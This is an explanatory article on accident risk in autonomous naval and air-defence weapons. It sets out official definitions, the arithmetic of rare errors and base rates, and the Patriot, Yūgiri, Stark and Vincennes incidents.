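# Accident Risk in Autonomous Weapons and the Role of Very Small Probabilities in Approving Them

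## What autonomous weapons are and how they can go wrong at sea

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and uses force against them without further action by an operator. Navies have had such weapons for well over a century, if sea mines count, and some now plan uncrewed ships and submarines that could carry missiles or mines far from any crew. All of these weapons can go wrong. In most accidents a navy would lose some equipment, but a few accidents could sink a ferry or hit another state's warship. Officials who approve these weapons therefore have to judge events that are very unlikely but would be very bad.

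### Who selects the target

The most widely used definitions come from the US military. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by the role a person plays in choosing the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the classification does not depend on how sophisticated the technology is.

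A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or particular groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank contacts, time the shot and home in on the target, so long as a person selects the target. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. Supervised weapons are therefore a kind of autonomous weapon, though people often speak as if they were a separate, milder category. In the common shorthand, the human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one and "out of the loop" when nobody supervises.

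Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on what counts as a group of targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense includes a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general type of vessel. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if a crew fires it at three frigates they have found off a headland, but autonomous if they send it to look for any frigate of that class. Munitions that lock on after launch are harder to classify, because the seeker may home on whatever is in its view when it switches on. The Department still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets will be in view, but its definition gives no figure for that probability.

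Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend more on how a force uses it than on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an aerial drone from the American firm Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike.

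No treaty defines autonomous weapons, but states have moved closer to a shared description. They discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report that includes a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the chair's remarks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Under that draft, a weapon could still qualify if a person had set the parameters of its targets. The United States takes a similar view of a missile sent after a type of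 ship. In November the member states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The American wording may also be about to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CSIS wants the new text to cover targeting software as well as the drones and munitions that the software controls. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

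### Four kinds of bad outcome

People use "accident" for several things that have different causes and different remedies.

A technical failure occurs when a part or a program does not do what its designers built it to do. For example, a torpedo's motor might cut out, causing the torpedo to sink without harming anyone. The Department of Defense uses "failure" more broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys and situations nobody anticipated.

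A mishap is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, whether or not a weapon is fired. For example, a mishap occurs if an armed, uncrewed patrol vessel runs down a fishing boat at night because its radar missed the boat's wooden hull.

In an unintended engagement, a weapon uses force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. For example, a ship's automatic gun might fire on a friendly helicopter. This can happen even when every component works, because the helicopter might meet the criteria that engineers wrote for an incoming missile. The Department's definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

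The last kind is a lawful attack that turns out badly. In September 1944 the American submarine *Sealion* torpedoed the *Rakuyo Maru*, an unmarked Japanese transport in an escorted convoy. The ship was carrying some 1,300 British and Australian prisoners of war, most of whom died. The torpedoes worked and hit the ship the captain had chosen, but he did not know prisoners were aboard. A more accurate torpedo would have produced the same result, and a machine in the captain's place would have needed the same information to avoid it.

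### Risk and its tail

Risk, in safety engineering, is the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. One common way to combine the two is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the products, which gives the expected loss:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Here each p is the probability of one outcome and each L is the size of its loss. In an invented example, a patrol boat has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, and a missile ship has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of starting a fight that kills 100,000. The expected loss for each is 0.1 deaths a year.

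A navy with a hundred of the patrol boats would see about one fatal accident a year and could learn from each. With a hundred of the missile ships, it would wait 10,000 years on average for the first catastrophe and have a spotless safety record until then. Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from very unlikely but very large losses, and in this example all of the missile ship's risk is tail risk. The name refers to the thin far end, or tail, of a graph of probabilities.

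Holding fire is also risky, because a ship's gun that never fires cannot stop an incoming missile. The Department of Defense therefore asks designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk of such engagements, which a weapon could reach by never engaging anything.

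### What naval weapons do without a person

The mine is the oldest of these weapons and the least supervised. The crew that lays it chooses its location and settings, and no person is involved after that. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it. An influence mine explodes when a passing ship's magnetic field, noise or water pressure matches its settings, and some models let a set number of ships go by first. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, held a torpedo and released it on detecting the sound of a submarine.

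All of these are autonomous weapons if the test is who selects the target, but the Department leaves mines out of Directive 3000.09. Governments had recognised the danger of accidents by 1907, when the Hague Convention on submarine mines prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The Convention also prohibited torpedoes that stay dangerous after they miss.

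A homing torpedo does less on its own than a mine, and it operates for minutes rather than months. The crew detects a target, estimates its position and course, and launches. Many heavy torpedoes trail a thin wire through which the submarine can steer them or call off the attack. The Department excludes munitions that an operator guides by wire from its policy on autonomous weapons, but if the wire breaks, the torpedo can continue using its own sonar. Light torpedoes dropped from aircraft usually have no wire. They run a search pattern and attack a contact that fits their settings. The "probability" in the American definition is the chance that this contact is the one the crew intended, which depends on how old the position estimate was and what else was in the water.

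Close-in guns protect a ship in the last seconds of a missile attack. The best known is the American Phalanx, in service since 1980. It combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars on one mount. In automatic mode it detects an approaching object, checks its speed and path against preset criteria, opens fire, and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells. The sailor at the console can stop it but may have little time to do so.

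Aegis is an air-defence system that links the radars and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, and on ships of several allied navies. Its crew can choose how automatic it is. In the more manual settings, people order each launch. In the most automatic, known as Auto-Special, Aegis launches missiles at contacts that meet rules the crew has entered, unless someone intervenes. Officers exercise their judgment earlier, when they write the rules and decide to switch the mode on. Phalanx and Aegis in their automatic modes are both operator-supervised weapons. The Department requires senior review, a high-level approval step, for certain autonomous weapons, but it exempts operator-supervised ones when they defend crewed ships against missiles and other objects.

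Drone boats are newer, and they have already seen combat. In January 2017 Houthi forces in Yemen struck the Saudi frigate *Al Madinah* with a remote-controlled boat carrying explosives. Since 2022 Ukrainian operators have used satellite links and video to steer boats full of explosives into Russian warships, and later versions have carried missiles. A person picks the target for these boats. CSIS says uncrewed surface vessels in general depend on a continuous link to an operator, and most would drift off course without it.

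American plans for larger uncrewed ships have changed several times. In 2021 the US Navy fired a missile from a prototype called *Ranger*. In 2025 it merged two programmes into the Modular Attack Surface Craft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*. The War Zone's *Navy Unmasks Its Vision For Fleet Of Uncrewed Modular Surface Attack Craft* reported that these craft could be fitted out for long-range strikes, among other missions. The Navy has since cancelled the competition for them in favour of a "family" of medium vessels from a commercial marketplace, as Gassler told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 testimony on the Navy's uncrewed fleet.

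The US Navy's largest uncrewed undersea project has been Orca, an "extra-large" vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) lists it among the service's main programmes. One early reason the Navy wanted Orca was to lay mines. A newer design, the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform, could carry a variety of payloads, according to the Navy League of the United States (2026), but these need not be weapons. So far, plans to arm the American uncrewed ships and submarines are better documented than any weapons in service on them.

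Only the broad outline of who would authorise them to fire is known. In July 2026 Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive weapons that select their own targets, and no official statement that it had not. Under the 2023 directive, a drone ship whose operators choose every target would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review. A supervised automatic gun would not need it either if it only defended an uncrewed vessel against objects such as missiles or other drones. A craft that found and attacked ships on its own would need senior review. Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce craft that need it too.

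### Why autonomy came early to the sea, and why accidents there are serious

Speed was the strongest reason to let a ship's defensive weapons fire without a person approving each shot. Anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. An antenna 20 metres up can detect a missile at a height of 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away at best. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one flying at 700 metres a second takes 40. A close-in gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to hit the slower missile and about two to hit the faster one. If several missiles arrived together, a crew that had to approve each shot would lose the ship.

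Supervising an autonomous weapon under water is difficult because supervision requires a working communication link. Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, except at very low frequencies that carry little data. Sound travels far, but at only about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to a craft 15 kilometres away and its reply take 20 seconds in total, and the signals can reveal the positions of both sender and receiver. A craft that is out of contact must either hold its fire or act alone until it comes up to communicate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main military attraction of autonomous weapons in general is that they can operate without reliable communications.

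The open ocean also has few civilians and no apartment blocks. An object that skims the water towards a warship at 300 metres a second is probably a missile, though it could be a friendly jet. Sorting objects by speed and course is far easier than telling combatants from civilians in a village.

That advantage shrinks in straits and port approaches, where warships share the water with ferries, fishing fleets and merchant ships. Ships carry more than four fifths of world trade by volume. A tanker may fly the Panamanian flag, belong to a Greek company, have a Filipino crew and carry Saudi oil to Japan, so attacking it by mistake can harm several states that have no part in the dispute.

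Rival navies also meet at close quarters, because any state's warships may sail the high seas and no front line keeps them apart. In peacetime they shadow one another for days, sometimes a few hundred metres apart. A destroyer carries about 300 people, and an attack on it is an attack on the state it belongs to. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that a mine attack on a single warship could be enough to trigger a state's right of self-defence.

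## Error rates: how a rare mistake becomes a likely event

An autonomous weapon has to sort its contacts, the objects its sensors detect, into those it will attack and those it will leave alone. A false positive is a harmless or friendly contact that the weapon classifies as hostile, such as a fishing boat mistaken for an attack craft. A false negative is a hostile contact that the weapon classifies as harmless or misses.

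Recognition software usually gives each contact a score for how closely it resembles a target. Engineers or commanders choose a threshold, and the weapon may fire on contacts that score above it. The scores of harmless and hostile contacts overlap, because some pleasure boats behave much like attackers. A higher threshold makes the weapon fire on fewer pleasure boats but let more attackers through, and a lower one does the opposite. To reduce both errors at once, a navy needs better sensors, better software or more time to look.

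Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks in software that warns a port about drone boats disguised as ordinary craft. One of the software's checks raises an alarm when a boat approaches the port faster than boats of its apparent type normally do. When Reifschneider replaced the separate limits for each type of boat with one shared limit, false alarms among pleasure boats fell from 10.4% to 8.8% of encounters, but detection of one set of simulated attacks also fell, from 95% to 90%. The shared limit was stricter for passenger ferries than their own limit had been, and 12 of 151 harmless ferry approaches set off the alarm.

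### What "99.99% accurate" leaves out

In an invented example, a fleet's weapons classify 200,000 contacts in a year, and only 20 of them are hostile. The base rate, the share of contacts that really are hostile, is 1 in 10,000. The weapons detect 95% of hostile contacts, wrongly classify 0.01% of harmless ones as hostile, and engage everything they classify as hostile.

- Correct engagements: 20 × 0.95 = 19
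- Wrong engagements: 199,980 × 0.0001 ≈ 20

About half of the fleet's attacks would hit the wrong target. A manufacturer could still truthfully call the weapons 99.99% accurate, because they would make only 21 mistakes in 200,000 decisions, including one missed attacker. Weapons that never fired would also be 99.99% accurate, since they would miss all 20 attackers but make one fewer mistake overall.

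A commander who has just seen a weapon fire wants to know how likely it is that the target was hostile. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

P(hostile, given that the weapon fired) = db / [db + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. With the numbers above, the result is 49%. If war breaks out and 2,000 of the 200,000 contacts are hostile, it rises to 99% with the same software. In a quiet year with two hostile contacts, it drops to 9%. With no hostile contacts at all, the weapons would still mistakenly attack about 20 contacts.

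Planners can fairly reply that no sensible navy would leave its weapons free to fire all year. If a crew switches a close-in gun to automatic only when it expects a missile attack, and only against fast objects heading for the ship, far more of the objects the gun assesses will be real missiles. This is a good reason to judge a weapon together with the rules for using it. But these limits protect against mistakes only while the crew is right about when an attack is likely. Without them, the fleet in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 5 in a million to get down to one wrong engagement a year, and a rate that low is very hard to demonstrate by testing.

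### Many chances to be wrong

The same arithmetic applies to any error that a weapon has many opportunities to make. If the chance of an error in one decision is p, the chance of getting that decision right is 1 − p. The chance of getting n independent decisions right in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

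| Number of decisions | Error chance of 1 in 10,000 each | Error chance of 1 in 1,000,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 200,000 | over 99.99% | 18% |
| 2,000,000 | over 99.99% | 86% |

An error with a 1 in 10,000 chance per decision becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 decisions. Even at one in a million, the fleet in the example would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong engagement in its first year and an 86% chance within ten years.

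The formula assumes that errors occur independently. If many weapons share a fault, their errors come in clusters, with longer quiet periods in between, but the average number of errors is still n × p.

Scharre (2016) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that failures in complex systems may be unlikely but are inevitable over a long enough time. This holds mathematically for any error whose chance stays above some fixed level, however small, but a navy does not operate a weapon forever. With an error chance of one in a billion, the example fleet would wait 5,000 years on average for its first wrong engagement, and the chance of one within a 30-year service life would be 0.6%. Whether a failure is practically inevitable therefore depends on p and n, and neither is public for most weapons.

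### Errors per what?

An error rate is a fraction, and the same weapon can look safe or dangerous depending on the denominator. Suppose the fleet in the example has 20 ships, each operating 5,000 hours a year for 25 years.

| Denominator | Wrong engagements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 20 in 200,000 contacts | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engagements | 20 in 39 engagements | 51% |
| Operating hours | 20 in 100,000 hours | 1 every 5,000 hours |
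| Fleet lifetime | 20 a year for 25 years | 500 |

The fleet looks safest when its error rate is measured per contact, and counting more objects as contacts can easily make it look safer still. If the software also counted every buoy and flock of gulls, the total might rise to two million and the error rate would fall to 1 in 100,000, with the same 20 wrong engagements. Hours spent in empty ocean lower the error rate per operating hour in much the same way.

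The rate per engagement cannot be diluted like this, but it is unstable when a weapon seldom fires. If a gun fires only once in ten years and the target is a friendly helicopter, its error rate is 100%. The rate also depends heavily on how many enemies appear. For an official deciding whether to approve a weapon, the lifetime total is the most informative figure, because it counts all the accidents the state would be accepting. It is also the hardest to calculate, because it requires a forecast of where and how often the navy will use the weapon.

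Reifschneider's results show how much an error rate can depend on its denominator. The closing-speed check raised false alarms in 4.3% of all harmless encounters, but in 31% of those where the boat came close to the port, the subset Reifschneider used to build simulated attacks. The software checked each boat once a minute, and one alarm was enough to count the whole encounter as a false alarm. Dividing the same alarms by the number of checks would have produced a lower rate.

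### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. It is land-based, but its automatic mode raises the same problems as the automatic modes of naval weapons. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon.

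In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system in which friendly aircraft reply with a code. They received no reply and fired. The Patriot missile killed both airmen, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

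The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, rather than just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

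The crew had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command, which ran the war, also found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar's battery with a missile (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). Nobody was hurt.

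On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the operators believed they were tracking a ballistic missile. According to Central Command's account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported a missile, the command centre agreed, and a second battery then detected what looked like the same missile coming towards it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

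John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that there was no ballistic missile and that radar interference had created a false track. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. When the track appeared, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

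The two accounts disagree about whether anyone ordered a launch. On either account, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence because their tracks were not independent. Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could generate such "ghost tracks" between them.

The causes of the crews' part in the errors dated from well before the war. Hawley (2007) reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but the Army had not fully fixed the problem or taught crews about it. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the computer. Hawley identified automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, but put much of the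 blame on the designers of the system and the training. Ding looks further back, to a development process in which crews could comment only when it was too late to change the basic design.

### A few errors among millions of observations

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war and published a short summary of its classified report. It counted about 60 Patriot batteries, 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, though the ratio from its figures is closer to 4,600 to 1.

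Many batteries could observe the same aircraft, so the Board reckoned that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. With that many, it wrote, "even very-low-probability failures could result in regrettable fratricide incidents", meaning attacks on one's own side. The Board did not estimate the probability of an error, but if each of two million observations had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a wrong engagement, the formula above gives an 86% chance of at least one wrong engagement.

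Patriot's error rate also depends on the denominator. Hawley calculated that two of the 11 engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the Army considered unacceptable. Two errors in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,500. If all 60 batteries had operated around the clock for the 30 days, the rate would have been one error every 21,600 battery-hours. Ding's figure is 25%, or three incidents in 12 engagements, but it counts the F-16 that fired on a battery as one of Patriot's own engagements, so Hawley's 18% is the better measure of how often Patriot fired in error.

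The danger was also spread unevenly, which an average does not show. The chance of being shot down may have been minute for an aircraft with working IFF on an ordinary course, but it was much higher for a Tornado with a dead transponder descending towards a battery with poor communications. The Board added that IFF had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the problem. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported an Army briefing that also warned that the share of aircraft positively identified in earlier exercises was too low.

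The Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The Board thought a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war, which had few missiles and many aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

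After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask first, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. It prevented further false positives at the risk of false negatives, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop. The Army later added checks to the firing process and changed its training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software.

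### Measured error rates for ships

Navies generally keep the error rates of their weapons secret. The recent public figures come from academic research, and none are for a naval weapon in service, but they show how well current methods recognise ships and how much worse those methods perform in unfamiliar conditions.

Detection systems can perform well in familiar surroundings. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes a camera system trained and tested in the same marina. About 95% of the objects it marked as vessels were vessels, and it found about 90% of the vessels present. But it only had to find vessels, which is much easier than telling a hostile vessel from a harmless one.

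Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested six AI models on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They trained each model on one collection of images, then tested it on the same collection and on another from a different satellite. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for each type of ship. Guessing among three types scores 33.3%. The best model scored 73.4% on images from the collection it was trained on, but no model scored above 45.6% on images from the other satellite.

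One of the models still had an ordinary accuracy of 64.5% on the unfamiliar images, even though it recognised none of the tankers or fishing boats. It recognised nearly all of the cargo ships, which made up 64.5% of the collection, so answering "cargo ship" every time would have produced the same score. Similarly, a weapon that never fires can be 99.99% accurate if targets are rare enough.

Recognizing targets by underwater sound is harder still. Software for torpedoes, mines or uncrewed submarines would need to notice when a sound comes from a type of ship it has never learned. In *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026), software wrongly rejected 30.0% of recordings of familiar types of ship as unknown when the individual vessel had appeared in its training data, and 45.1% when the vessel was new. Its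 ability to separate known types from unknown ones fell from 71.0 to 54.3, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. About three quarters of the test recordings that the researchers could match to a named vessel came from vessels that were also in the training data, so a single overall score would have overstated the software's performance on new vessels, and many of the ships a weapon meets in war would be new to it.

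Reifschneider's port-defence study comes closest to the problem of picking out an attacker in ordinary traffic. Its two motion checks together raised false alarms in 37 of 757 harmless encounters, or 4.9%. The rate was 12.3% among pleasure boats, which a fast attacker would most plausibly imitate. On direct approaches at moderate speed, the checks caught 93–94% of simulated attackers disguised as pleasure boats. Reifschneider had no recordings of real attacks and used ships' own position broadcasts instead of radar, so the rates could be quite different in a real port.

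A false-alarm rate of 4.9% is nearly 500 times the 0.01% in the invented example. It would produce about 9,800 false alarms a year from that fleet's 200,000 contacts. The comparison is a little unfair, because Reifschneider set the thresholds to allow about 5% false alarms and recommends the checks only for alerting people, who can then take a closer look.

Designers could get much closer to 0.01% by requiring several checks to agree before a weapon fires. Three independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 5%, would all give a false positive only 0.0125% of the time. But if each check caught 95% of attackers, all three would agree on only 86% of them, so the weapon would miss about one attacker in seven. The combined false-positive rate would also be that low only if the checks failed for unrelated reasons, which was not the case for the Patriot batteries that confirmed one another's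 ghost missile.

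## Unintended engagements: what the naval record shows

Warships have made the same kinds of mistake as the Patriot batteries in Iraq. In three well-documented cases, a warship shot down an aircraft that the ship's crew did not want to harm, and in a fourth, a warship failed to defend itself against a real attack. All four ships had automated defences, but people made the most important decisions. The cases are therefore better evidence of how crews and automated systems fail together than of how a weapon might fail alone.

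### The *Yūgiri*, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was practising with its Phalanx guns about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise. An American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack aircraft, was towing the target. The ship's crew was supposed to identify the jet first, then find and shoot at the target behind it, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Instead, a gun fired at the jet at 50 rounds a second. The engines caught fire and both airmen ejected. A boat from the *Yūgiri* picked them up within minutes, and the pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face.

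A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem (*Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996). The official investigation instead concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake (*Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996).

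It is not publicly known what the gun's display showed or why the gun tracked the jet. A towed target has almost the same speed and path as the aircraft towing it, so the exercise relied on the crew to tell them apart. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the tow cable was only 100 metres long.

This is an unintended engagement in the plainest sense. The crew meant to shoot at one object and hit another.

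### The *Stark*, 1987

The crew of the American frigate *Stark* made the opposite error. On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the ship was patrolling the Persian Gulf when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure, according to the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form.

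The crew had known about the aircraft for an hour. An American radar plane reported it when it was about 200 nautical miles away. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives the sequence that followed:

- 21:02: The ship's sensors detected that the fighter's radar had briefly locked on to the ship.
- 21:03: A radar operator asked to send the pilot a standard warning. The officer in charge of the watch replied, "No, wait."
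- 21:05: The fighter turned towards the ship, but the crew missed the turn.
- 21:07: The pilot launched the first missile from 22.5 nautical miles away.
- 21:08: The crew radioed the pilot for the first time.
- 21:09: The first missile hit.

The watch officer had assumed that the aircraft would fly past. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day and had never attacked one, so the assumption was reasonable for any single flight. But the crew had also let it lower their readiness for the rare exception. When the attack began, nobody was at the weapons control officer's post, the technician who operated the Phalanx gun had left the room on personal business, and the gun was on standby.

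The ship also had a receiver that should have recognised the missiles' radar and sounded an alarm. Its operator had switched off the sound, which made the receiver less useful against a real attack. He said later that he had done so because the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from other work.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the *Stark*'s combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The Navy allowed the captain and the watch officer to resign without courts-martial. Three days before the attack, the crew of the destroyer *Coontz* had handled a similar approach much better. They challenged the Iraqi pilot at 39 miles, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear and loaded a missile on the launcher, and the pilot never turned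 towards them.

The *Stark* is the best naval example of the danger of leaving an automatic defence switched off, though the automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The Phalanx searched for targets even on standby, but nothing indicates that it detected the missiles. They may have approached along the edge of its blind zone, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

According to the Institute, the Iraqi attack was itself a mistake. The pilot made a false positive error by attacking a ship from a country that was practically Iraq's ally, and the *Stark*'s crew made a false negative error by failing to recognize a real threat.

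### The *Vincennes*, 1988

After the attack on the *Stark*, the United States revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Less than 14 months after the attack, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists the *Stark* attack among the factors that influenced the captain's decision.

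On the morning of 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting small Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Iran Air Flight 655 then took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airport.

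Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, detected the airliner almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had told his superior he would engage at 20 miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away before turning the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

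Investigators later compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had told the captain:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | The code that the airport tower had assigned | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision |
| Path | Inside a civilian air corridor, about 3 miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

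The first error came from a confusing control. To question an aircraft by IFF, an operator had to place an electronic window over its position. The window did not follow the aircraft, and the operator left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. There it picked up a single military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew continued to identify the aircraft as one.

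The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who firmly expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit that expectation. The investigation also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which the petty officer read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and others took it for altitude. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and the large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude.

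The crew also gave weight to the airliner's failure to answer their warnings. They had broadcast these on military and civilian distress frequencies, but the wording did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. The investigators thought the pilots were probably not listening to the civilian frequency because they were busy with take-off and two air traffic control centres.

The investigation found no negligence or culpable conduct by American personnel and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. Of the two senior officers who reviewed the investigation, General George Crist thought the last altitude report may have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Ding adds in *Machine Failing* that the *Vincennes* was inside Iranian territorial waters at the time.

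This case gives supporters of automation a strong argument, because Aegis had accurate data and the investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired had he relied on it alone. But Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and local instructions required ships to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A fully automatic weapon with the same instruction could also have classified an approaching aircraft that did not respond as hostile. Crowe thought the crew would probably have done the same even if no one had labeled the aircraft an F-14. Better use of the data would have removed one cause of the accident, but commanders would still have had to write a safer rule.

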